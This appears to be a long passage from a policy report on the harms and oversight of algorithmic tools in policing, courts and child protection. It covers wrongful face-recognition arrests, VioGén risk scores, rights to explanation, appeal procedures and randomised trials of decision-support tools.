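Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, was in custody for almost twice as long. In spring 2025 somebody used stolen identities and false identity documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a false identity card through Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

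Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures. The mistake was serious because, as the police chief later explained, the photograph on a false card need not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match would not have established who was in the bank. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports a claim in Lipps's lawsuit that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. A Fargo detective sought one, and US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was babysitting. She had not known about the warrant, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

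Lipps regained her freedom around Christmas Eve, after roughly 163 days. The match may not account for all of that time, because Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations. Prosecutors dismissed the charges after her lawyer produced bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, a lawyer could not explain why the records took months to reach the state, but said the dismissal came fairly quickly once they did, so most of the delay came from getting the evidence to someone who could act on it.

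According to her lawsuit, Lipps returned to find that she had lost her home, car and belongings. No court has yet ruled on her claims. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city admits it had no written policy on facial recognition and no training of its own, but denies breaking the law. The city also argues that any fault "belongs to Lipps or to other parties the city doesn't control".

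After the police chief admitted that his department had made mistakes, it issued five temporary rules (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). Only criminal investigators may use the technology, a commander must approve each case and track each submission, and searches must go through state or federal bodies instead of another local force's system. These rules might have prevented the search that identified Lipps, but they would not help the next person wrongly identified in an approved search, because none requires the police to check where that person was at the time of the crime.

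Asking the suspect is not enough either, as Robert Dillon's case shows. He denied everything when police phoned him months before his arrest. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that he also offered to cooperate, but that when he rang his local police about the call, an employee told him it sounded like a hoax. His response made no difference because nobody had to check what he said.

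These cases show how much harm a wrong match can do but not how often it happens. Lists of known wrongful arrests, such as one published by the ACLU of Georgia, omit the total number of arrests that followed face searches. They are also more likely to include people with good records of where they were. A man who was home alone that day would have no timesheet to show, and he might still be fighting the charge or have pleaded guilty to end it.

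Officials may not have a complete count either. Jacksonville's prosecutors told Action News Jax that they had identified two cases, Richardson's and Dillon's, in which the sheriff's facial recognition helped point to the wrong suspect. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, then described another man, whom she calls Nick, caught up in a botched investigation by the same office. A court order separated him from his daughter, and a police report remained on file after a judge ordered it expunged.

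### What women learned about their VioGén scores

People who ask the police for help, including the women whom Spain's VioGén system rates, can also lack notice. For Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), an expert on gender violence interviewed 31 women whom the police had assessed between 2019 and 2021. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered to examine the system internally, but the interior ministry never accepted.

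Eticas has published two conflicting accounts of how many of the 31 women knew their score. Its audit report says that 35% were not told, but its web summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, says that only 35% were told. The number who did not know was therefore either 11 or 20, so at least a third had no chance to object to a rating that decided how often the police would contact them.

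Some of the women did not understand what the system was for. One thought the score was used to work out how many metres a restraining order would cover. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, which they usually had to answer straight after an attack. One woman had an anxiety attack during it and went to hospital. A representative of a survivors' organisation said few women know they can ask for a lawyer at this stage.

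Eticas says the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. The women came from four regions, and all were contacted through the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, so they were in touch with an organisation that could help them. The sample left out women who stayed with their partners or were killed by them. The interviews also took place before the 2025 overhaul of VioGén. A better study would draw a random sample of women from police records, contact them safely, and compare their answers with what officers recorded telling them.

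A woman who is told her rating would also need an honest explanation of what it means. According to Eticas, the developers of an earlier version set the thresholds partly so that the number of women in each band would fit the resources available to protect them. That may be unavoidable, since a force cannot guard everybody, but a woman who hears "low risk" will probably take it as a judgement about her husband alone. She should be told that it also reflects how many officers are available.

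### When protecting one person restricts another

A risk rating can widen or narrow a woman's choices. If an officer tells her that she is in high danger and explains why, she can stay with relatives or ask someone else to collect the children. A protection order can also give her access to income support, priority for social housing and help finding work, according to Eticas. If she is living in Spain without papers, it also opens a route to legal residence.

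But the same process can be dangerous for her. According to Eticas, if the court does not confirm the violence and refuses the order, the authorities begin to deport her. Some mothers delayed going to the police because the father kept his visiting rights, and a restraining order would keep them away while he was alone with the children. A woman needs to know what may follow from a report before she makes it.

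A protection order that gives a woman more choices takes some from her partner, who may have to leave his home. The agency responsible therefore needs to measure separately how much choice each of them has, because a single measure of "user satisfaction" would be meaningless here. It should record how long she waited for protection and how long he lived under restrictions before somebody heard his side.

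The two people's rights to notice can also conflict. If police invite the man to respond before they act, he has time to hurt her. If they later give him full reasons, he may learn that a neighbour told them about his threats. The usual legal compromise for the first problem is an emergency order followed by a prompt hearing. For the second, a judge can see all the evidence and tell him the substance of the case without details that would identify a witness. Both compromises limit his ability to respond, so they are easier to justify when they last days rather than months.

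### Whether a person can change the score

A defendant who knows his score and the reasons for it may still be unable to change the score. Computer scientists call the ability to get a different result *recourse*. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu studied it in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), with lending as a main example.

Let x be the facts the system holds about a person and f(x) the score it computes from them. The result is unfavourable if f(x) is at or above a threshold t. Let A(x) be the set of changes that this person can actually make. The person has recourse if A(x) contains some change a for which

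f(x + a) < t

A borrower turned down for having too much debt may be able to change the decision by paying some off. But many pretrial risk scores depend almost entirely on age and criminal history, which a defendant cannot change.

Suppose a tool gives a defendant two points for being under 23, three for another open charge, and one for each earlier conviction, up to three (the numbers are invented). It recommends detention at five points or more. A 21-year-old with another open charge and one earlier conviction scores six. His score stays at six even if he finds a job, moves in with his mother and starts drug treatment. It will drop to four when he turns 23, but the judge will decide before then.

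He has two other options. The first is to correct the record, which changes the data about him but not his circumstances. If a court dismissed the open charge last month and nobody updated the database, his score should be three, and the tool should recommend release. The second is to argue for leniency on grounds other than the score, such as the treatment programme or his youth.

Adding employment or housing to the formula would nominally give defendants more recourse, but it would also penalise people who can't find work or afford a stable address. Some defendants could also lower their scores without becoming less likely to offend. A score without recourse can be a reasonable choice if the court gives people the time and information to correct errors in it and lets them raise factors it leaves out. If the judge follows the score automatically, a defendant whose record is correct has no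 way to change the decision.

Recourse in this sense cannot correct a wrong face match. Richardson needed someone to look at evidence the software did not have. For a woman in VioGén, the unfavourable result is usually a low score, and she can sometimes change it by supplying facts that she or the officer left out, as when one woman's rating rose to extreme after a lawyer helped her.

### Three rights to reasons

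How well a person can use these options depends on what the law lets them see. Courts and legislators have decided this in three rather different ways.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk tool, Eric Loomis objected that he could not test his score because the company kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court held that he could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes, and that this was enough if judges also received written warnings about the tool's limits. Loomis therefore had his inputs and his score, but not how the tool calculated it. He could find an error in his record, but could not tell whether correcting it would have changed his score. The warnings went to the judge and did not explain Loomis's score.

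In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, because she couldn't use it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

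This amounts to giving her f(x + a) for some relevant changes. A defendant could use the same information to find out which mistakes in his record matter. If he learns that he would have scored low at 30, he can't change his age, but he knows that his youth counted against him and can dispute whether it should. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not bind police or criminal courts. The directive that covers them gives people a right to see their data, but the wording of that right does not mention the logic behind a decision.

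Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to many police and court systems. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a person made the final decision. But EU and national laws can make exceptions, and people may be unable to use the right until December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

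| Source | What the person can learn | What it helps them do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Their own data and score | Correct the record | How the data produced the score |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | How their data led to the result | Find which facts mattered and dispute them | Police and criminal courts |
| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | See whether to attack the score or the other reasons | Nothing before the decision, and exceptions in law |

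None of these fits a face match very well. Telling Lipps that the software found her face similar would have been true, but she could have done nothing with it. She needed to know that the picture came from a false card and that nobody had searched the surveillance footage. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court came closer to requiring this kind of detail when it ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the search that had led to him, including the software's error rates. That right helps a defendant prepare for trial, so someone in Lipps's position would still be in jail when it took effect.

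The person also has to know that an AI system was involved. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but for police it refers to the older directive, which lets national law delay or restrict notice. A public register is a partial substitute. UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), a guide from a United Nations crime research institute, advises police to disclose which AI systems they use, and what oversight and rights apply. Choudhury could have learned from such a register that British police search custody photographs, but not that they had found his.

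### Feeling fairly treated

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested which of these safeguards make a decision seem fair. They asked 267 people to judge loan decisions in an invented scenario, varying whether there was an explanation, a human overseer or a way to contest the result. Explanations improved people's ratings of the information they received, and a way to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect. Some participants commented that they wanted a person involved but worried about delay.

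In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia compared human and AI judges. People thought the human proceedings were fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. They preferred human judges more because of beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than because they doubted a machine could hear them out. If so, better evidence that a system is accurate might improve its reputation more than adding a sympathetic official would.

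Zoë Hobson and colleagues' *Artificial fairness?* (2021) tested how people judge police decisions made by an algorithm or an officer. Participants judged the same decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it. But reading about a successful use of the algorithm made them more willing to support such tools in general, because they trusted the decision more. Public approval can therefore rise after a few good results, regardless of what happens to the people affected by the tool's errors.

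Participants in these experiments judged stories and were not in jail themselves. More importantly, feeling fairly treated is different from being able to change the outcome. One police force might explain its matches kindly and offer an appeal form, but reject nearly every sound appeal. Another might send a curt letter, but release people the next day if their bank records clear them. The experiments suggest that the first force would do better in a survey, at least among people who don't know how appeals end, but Lipps would have been much better off with the second.

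How people feel they were treated still matters, especially for those who need to come forward. In a 2019 Spanish survey, only 21.7% of women who had suffered gender violence had reported it. One woman Eticas interviewed said that police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to another city, where officers treated her well and VioGén rated her risk as high. Many women would have given up after the first attempt, and the system could not have protected them without assessing them. Agencies should therefore ask people how they were treated, but report the answers alongside the four measures, never in place of them.

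### A notice and appeal procedure

An appeal form added at the end of a project won't help people contest a decision if nobody kept the evidence for it. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues therefore argue for building ways to challenge decisions into a system throughout its development, including human review on request and tools for outside scrutiny. For a face search, this means storing the picture the operator submitted, its source, the full candidate list and the operator's notes. For a risk score, it means storing the inputs and the formula version, so that someone can correct a wrong input and recalculate the score.

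Police forces and courts could then use the following procedure.

1. **Look for evidence that would clear the person.** Before an arrest or another serious step, the investigator writes down what would show the output to be wrong and tries to obtain it. If a warning might make a suspect flee or endanger somebody, the investigator can go to an employer or bank instead, with legal authority where necessary. In an emergency this check can follow the action, but it should start the same day.

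2. **Give notice in writing.** When the decision takes effect, the person and their lawyer receive a page in a language they can read. It explains what the machine produced, what data it used, who checked the output, what other evidence there is and how to object. A defendant gets the inputs to his score, and a victim gets her risk rating and what protection comes with it.

3. **Make someone sign for secrecy.** UNICRI advises police to explain what they cannot disclose and why. If even that would endanger a witness or an investigation, a senior official who is not on the case records the reason and sets a date to reconsider it. Otherwise a short delay can easily become permanent.

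4. **Review the most restrictive decisions first.** Anyone in custody gets a review within one working day, and so does a victim who says that her protection is inadequate. People under lesser restrictions might wait a week. The reviewer must be new to the case and able to change the decision, or to put the evidence directly before a judge or prosecutor who can.

5. **Make the agency collect the records.** The person only has to say where the evidence is, such as at a workplace or a bank. The agency then requests it and reports what it found. A person who can't remember where they were should not lose the review for that reason, because the agency still has to show what supports its decision apart from the machine's output.

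6. **Answer facts and arguments separately.** If a fact was wrong, staff correct it and run the search or score again. If the person argues that the system left something out, the reviewer decides whether that justifies a different outcome and gives written reasons. "The score remains high" does not answer the second kind of objection.

7. **Undo the consequences.** The agency tells every organisation that received the wrong result, withdraws any warrant, and removes photographs and reports that it no longer has grounds to keep. It confirms this to the person in writing, with a letter they can show an employer or landlord.

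8. **Publish the four measures.** The figures should show the longest cases as well as the average, and the results for different groups. The agency also needs to check a random sample of cases that nobody challenged, because people who never appeal may have been wronged just as often.

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, and the procedure costs money. If 100 people a month ask for a review and each review takes four hours, an agency needs about three full-time staff. Some guilty people will use the procedure to delay a case or to learn what the police know, which is one reason to let investigators check records before they speak to a suspect.

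The procedure also has to work when more than one police force is involved. Lipps was in Tennessee, the case against her was in Fargo, and the search came from West Fargo. The force that seeks the warrant should therefore have to run the review, wherever the arrest happens, and start it the same day. Under this rule, somebody from Fargo would have had to call the jail in Tennessee on 15 July, ask Lipps where she had been during the thefts, and request her bank records.

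## Testing the person and the machine together

An appeal corrects one decision at a time, so it can't show whether an agency's staff decide better with a tool than without it. Testing the tool alone can't show this either, as researchers found in Copenhagen's emergency call centre.

### More accurate software, much the same decisions

In a randomised trial published in 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested whether software could help emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software analysed about 169,000 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls. The software alone recognised 85.0% of confirmed arrests, while dispatchers without its help recognised 77.5%. Among the flagged calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with an alert and 90.5%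 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The software mostly found the same patients as the dispatchers. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests without seeing an alert, so even if they had believed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. They also had reason to doubt the alerts, since only about one flagged call in eight was a cardiac arrest. A small benefit is still possible, because a simple calculation shows that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7.

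Speech software has improved a lot since then. In 2023 Jonathan Wenstrup and colleagues reported that a newer program recognised more strokes than call-takers did on Copenhagen's medical helpline. But they ran it on recorded calls, so they didn't measure what call-takers would have done with its alerts.

An accurate prediction can also concern an outcome the decision cannot change. A family may be very likely to lose a child to foster care whether or not anyone investigates this week's report. If a hotline sends an investigator because that family's risk score is high, it may have nobody left for a family that an investigation would help.

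### Outcomes that nobody sees

In Copenhagen, an ambulance crew or a hospital eventually found out what was wrong with the patient, whatever the dispatcher had decided. But when a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay bail, the court never learns how he would have behaved if released.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or "label". It makes a simple check of the tool misleading. Suppose a judge releases high-scoring defendants only when they have a job and family in court. Few of them offend, so the tool appears to exaggerate the danger, but it might have been right about the high-scoring defendants the judge kept in jail.

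Angelova and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of bail judges by using the court's shift system. An agency that has not yet adopted a tool can do better by showing reviewers the tool's output in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can be learned from this design.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 arrestees in each half.

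| What happened | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 135 | −15 |
| Released, not arrested again | 550 | 545 | −5 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |

The first row shows that the tool prevented 15 mistaken releases. We don't know how many people got bail needlessly in either column, but we can work out the change in that number. A coin toss formed the two groups, so each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If five fewer of them went free, five more must have got bail.

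The tool in this example trades 15 fewer mistaken releases for five more needless bails. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the court compares the two errors. Let c be the harm of one needless bail divided by the harm of one mistaken release, m the share of arrestees released and arrested again, and g the share released and not arrested again. Then

change in harm = (m with tool − m without) − c × (g with tool − g without)

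In the example, this is −0.015 + 0.005c. The tool reduces harm if c is below 3 and increases it if c is above 3.

Researchers can also use the same records to estimate how the tool would have done alone, without letting it decide any cases. If the judge released a person, the court knows whether bail would have been needless. If the judge and the tool both chose bail, they were equally right or wrong. The only unknown cases are those in which the judge imposed bail and the tool recommended release. Researchers can assume first that all these people would have been arrested again if released, and then that none would. The true difference between the judge and the tool lies between the two results, and the range is narrow when such cases are rare.

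When an agency has already given the tool to everyone, researchers have to look for accidents that made access to it close to random. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical constraint in a county's case management system that had made a child-protection score available in some cases but not others. Such accidents are hard to find, and critics can always argue that the cases with and without the score differed in some other way.

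### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing there, a judge either imposes cash bail or accepts a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It scores the risks that the arrestee will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these results into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

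The interim data cover 1,891 people, each counted at their first arrest during the trial. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still rejected it in many cases, usually to be more lenient. The decisions did not become detectably more accurate, with no significant change in mistaken releases, needless bail or the two combined, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female arrestees.

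Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, but they may not be precise enough to detect a useful benefit. Suppose a judge releases three-quarters of arrestees without bail and a quarter of those released are arrested again. A plain comparison of 1,891 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in the error rate, but would usually miss a five-point fall. Adjusting for the arrestees' characteristics, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, improves these chances somewhat. The data also come from only about 40% of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final findings.

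The evidence against letting the tool decide alone is stronger. The tool would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judge did, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant. Its overall error rate for non-white arrestees was also significantly higher than the judge's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then compared the judge with the tool at values of c, the cost ratio, from 0.01 to 100. The judge clearly did better once c reached 1.78. Below that the data were inconclusive, and the tool did not clearly do better at any ratio they tried.

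A judge can convert this ratio, c, into a probability using the formula for alert thresholds, where acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). At a ratio of 1.78, bail is justified only for someone with more than a 64% chance of committing a new crime. The threshold falls to 50% at a ratio of 1 and 20% at 0.25. About a quarter of the people in the trial were later arrested for a new crime. A court that routinely sets bail for people with a 30% risk is implicitly treating a needless bail as less than half as bad as a mistaken release.

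The trial's definition of an error has limits too. It treats bail as correct if the person would have offended if released without it. But some people pay bail and offend anyway, so the bail didn't prevent the offence. Others sign a bond and stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it whether to impose bail. Llama 3 too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge, in every group. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and language models have become far more capable since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A newer model with the same inputs would still have no information about the hearing itself, though. Anyone with the trial's records could run a current model on them for much less than a new trial would cost.

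### Better results in child protection

Trials in child protection have been more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A program much like Douglas County's gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home, based mainly on the family's history and not on the new allegation. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could see the score for a random half of families. They didn't have to consult it, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

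In the sample of 4,681 children, giving teams the score left the overall investigation rate unchanged, at about 30%, but fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. Grimon and Mills give two figures for this fall. It is 21% in the February 2026 abstract and 29% in a detailed table of results (0.06 fewer visits per child, from an average of 0.21). The statistical uncertainty matters more than this discrepancy, because the 95% interval for the table's figure is roughly 6% to 51%.

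The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by obeying the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. Meeting notes suggest that teams with the score talked more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. The gains were largest in complicated cases. A test that measured only how well the score predicted removals, or how closely staff followed it, would not have detected these effects.

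These results warrant caution. The combined measure of harm only just reached statistical significance. The hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction, but they report similar results for the full sample. The estimated effects on which families teams investigated also changed slightly from an earlier draft after Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to meetings where nobody opened the tool. The study is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues.

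*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. In this trial, staff did act on high scores. Children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care more often and received more services, while little changed for the others. There were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards.

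This is probably good news, but fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries would be. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours and teachers might have reported, so reports can fall even if the child was not in danger at home. Foster care is also a severe intervention. A parent who lost a child because of a high score would want to know whether the child was safer as a result, and a count of later reports can't fully show that.

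A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, found much less. Eiermann and colleagues recorded meetings during this trial and found two decisions that a high score had changed. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial had too few usable cases to detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic. Eiermann and colleagues argue that the teams' habit of discounting middling or unwelcome scores limits what any such tool can achieve.

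### The average of 106 experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But when the person and the AI were also compared separately, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

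The first result matters most to an agency that must keep a person in charge, because the law may not let it use the machine alone. The second result suggests what the agency loses by keeping a person, but only if the machine outperformed the person and the experiment included every error that matters.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The Colorado trial fits this pattern, since the teams knew about the allegation and the program lacked that information. Dane County does not, because the judge made fewer errors of one important kind than the tool, yet its advice led to no detectable improvement. The findings are averages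 over many short tasks, mostly with volunteers, so they are a poor basis for predicting what one court will do.

These experiments mostly predate capable general-purpose AI. Ethan Goh and colleagues later ran two trials with doctors using GPT-4. In 2024 they found that doctors solved diagnostic cases about equally well with and without it, although GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who worked without it. In 2025 they found that it improved doctors' decisions about how to manage patients. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the two trials show how much a model's usefulness can depend on the task.

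### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What staff saw | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | An alert | Individual dispatchers | No significant gain in arrests recognised |
| Dane County | Scores and a recommendation | One judge | More agreement, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | A score | Teams from a pool of about 170 | Fewer injuries, same investigation rate |
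| Northampton County | A score with the case records | Supervisors | More placements at highest risk, fewer later reports |
| Douglas County | A score | Small teams | Few decisions changed, too few cases for outcomes |

Douglas County's teams saw only a score, and little changed, so the table does not establish that scores help and recommendations do not. The distinction could still matter, because a score gives staff something to interpret, whereas a recommendation asks them to agree or disagree. Albright found in Kentucky that a recommendation can shift decisions without adding any information.

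Staff involvement in the design is another possible explanation. In the Colorado trial, the developers agreed with local partners on which facts the program would use, designed it around needs workers had expressed, and trained staff with cases where following the score would be wrong. This probably helped people use it sensibly. But Douglas County also helped develop its tool, working with the same research centre, so involvement alone is not enough.

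There is more evidence that it matters whether staff have information the machine lacks. The Colorado meeting notes show teams using the allegation and recent changes in the family, and the gains came in the cases where such facts were hardest to weigh. In Copenhagen, the software analysed the same call the dispatcher heard. But the Dane County judge presumably also had facts that the tool lacked. Extra information may help only when the tool also saves staff work. Reading a family's history takes a team some effort, while a judge can read a short criminal record quickly.

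The number of people deciding also matters. Angelova and colleagues found that judges differ widely in how well they use a tool, so the results of a trial with one judge may not apply to others. If Dane County's judge was already careful, there was less to improve, and a court full of hasty judges might have gained more. In Colorado, several people discussed the decisions together, which may help by itself. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities between groups more when teams were larger.

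A trial's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. The Dane County trial measured whether the judge's decision matched what a person would have done if released, while the Colorado trial measured whether children got hurt. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at removals from home, they would have reported no clear reduction. Ben-Michael and colleagues might have found an effect in either direction if they had looked at lost jobs, or at nights in jail for people who could not pay bail.

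Chance could also explain part of the disagreement, because each trial has wide margins of error. The five trials differ in almost everything, so nobody can separate these explanations. A trial that changed one feature at a time could separate them, for example by showing some teams a score and others the same score with a recommendation. Until someone runs such a trial, an agency has good reason to expect more from a tool that summarises a long record for people who know the current case than from one that repeats what they already know. It should still test the tool on its own staff.

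### The people in the trials

None of these trials lists the agency of the people affected among its main outcomes. They measured arrests, injuries, placements and recognised emergencies, but did not report whether anyone learned that a score played a part, had a chance to respond, or got a decision changed. The closest measure of agency is the number of investigations, because an investigation restricts a family's life, and in Colorado that number stayed the same.

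The trial designs limited how much people could know. The Dane County calculation assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a man about his high score and he behaves differently as a result, the trial can't separate that change from the effect of bail. Arrestees therefore did not know whether the judge had seen a score.

In Colorado, families whose reports did not lead to an investigation often never learned that anyone had reported them. Investigators who visited the other families could not see the score. This made the experiment cleaner, since a high score could not influence what an investigator found in the home. It also meant that investigators could not fully explain to parents who asked why they had come.

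An agency can give people proper notice with little harm to the trial. Everyone in both groups can receive the same notice, stating that a program scores their case, that the reviewer may or may not see the score, and how to correct the record. The notice might change people's behaviour, but it should do so equally in both groups. If a person challenges a decision, the agency should disclose the score and whether the reviewer saw it. Disclosure makes the trial slightly less precise, but leaving someone in jail to protect the data would be much worse.

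The trials provide more evidence about reviewers' agency. The Colorado teams could ignore the score without monitoring by managers or professional consequences. They consulted it anyway and still made their own decisions, so a tool can evidently influence people without taking control from them.

### A protocol for an agency's own trial

Before the trial, the agency should run the tool for a few months and store its output where reviewers can't see it. This shows how often the tool disagrees with staff and how common the outcome is. If staff already catch nine in ten of the cases it flags, as in Copenhagen, the agency may decide the possible gain isn't worth a trial.

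Trials should usually randomise people or households rather than individual reports. Children in the Colorado trial averaged more than two reports each, and families that switched between groups would make the groups harder to compare. Grimon and Mills therefore assigned mothers at random and kept their children in the same group for later reports. In Douglas County, by contrast, teams were randomly assigned each day, so a family could get the score one month and not the next.

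If staff might carry over habits from cases with the score to cases without it, the agency can randomise whole teams or courtrooms. That takes many more cases, because decisions by the same judge resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of cases per judge and r measures how alike a judge's decisions are. With 100 cases per judge and an r of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many cases. In either design, the agency should include as many reviewers as it can.

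One group of cases should get current practice, and a second should get the same practice plus the software's output. A third group can test a safeguard, such as having staff record their own judgement before they see the score. The software must stay the same throughout, because if the vendor replaces the model halfway, the agency has two short trials instead of one. The trial doesn't need a group in which the machine decides alone, since the agency can use the records to estimate a range for how it would perform.

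The main outcome should be something that matters to the people affected, that the tool was not trained to predict, and that the agency does not itself decide. Hospital injuries meet all three conditions, but foster placements do not, because the agency decides them. Where there are two kinds of error, the agency must decide how much weight to give each relative to the other before it sees any results, in a meeting that includes people who have experienced each kind. It should also publish the results under other weightings, so that readers who disagree can apply their own. The outcomes should also include the four measures of notice, response, successful challenge and time under restraint.

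The number of cases a trial needs depends on the smallest improvement worth having. Under the assumptions used above for Dane County, with both kinds of error counted equally, a trial needs about 7,600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the error rate, and about 21,000 for a three-point fall. Few agencies see that many people in a year, which is a good reason for several to run one trial together.

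The agency should name a few subgroups in advance and check that each will be large enough. In Colorado, the score appeared to remove a large gap in investigations between low-risk black children and other low-risk children. This could be an important benefit, but the sample had only 170 black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. A percentage based on 23 children can be off by 20 points in either direction. Reassuring results need the same caution. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but it may still have done so. An agency should report how large a disparity its data can rule out.

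A committee independent of the agency and the vendor should decide when to stop the trial. If it checks the results five times and stops whenever they look significant at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when the tool has none. A common remedy is to stop early for success only if the probability of such a result by chance is below one in 1,000. For signs of harm the committee can use a looser limit, perhaps one in 100, because continuing with a harmful tool is worse than abandoning a useless one. Some events should trigger an immediate review regardless of the statistics, such as a wrongful detention or a death in a case where the reviewer changed a decision because of the tool's output.

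After the last case enters the trial, the agency should also continue to withhold the comparison group's scores from its teams until it has counted the outcomes, unless the committee finds that the tool clearly works. On 30 March 2022, the day after the Colorado trial ended, teams got the score for every family, including those in the comparison group. The two groups then became more alike, which is partly why Grimon and Mills limited their hospital results to the first year. An agency should also write down beforehand which result would lead it to reject the tool, because by the time the results arrive it will have paid for the software and trained the staff.

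## Monitoring the system in use and withdrawing it when it fails

A tool that does well in a trial may do worse a year later because the vendor has changed the software, the cases are different or reviewers have stopped looking closely. An agency can notice the decline only if it keeps the right records. British police have been able to run face searches on the national database since 2013, but most forces still lack such records.

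### The 2026 inspection of face searches

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective facial recognition after laboratory tests found bias in the software. Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including the Metropolitan Police, Northumbria and Gwent, in March and April 2026, and reported in November.

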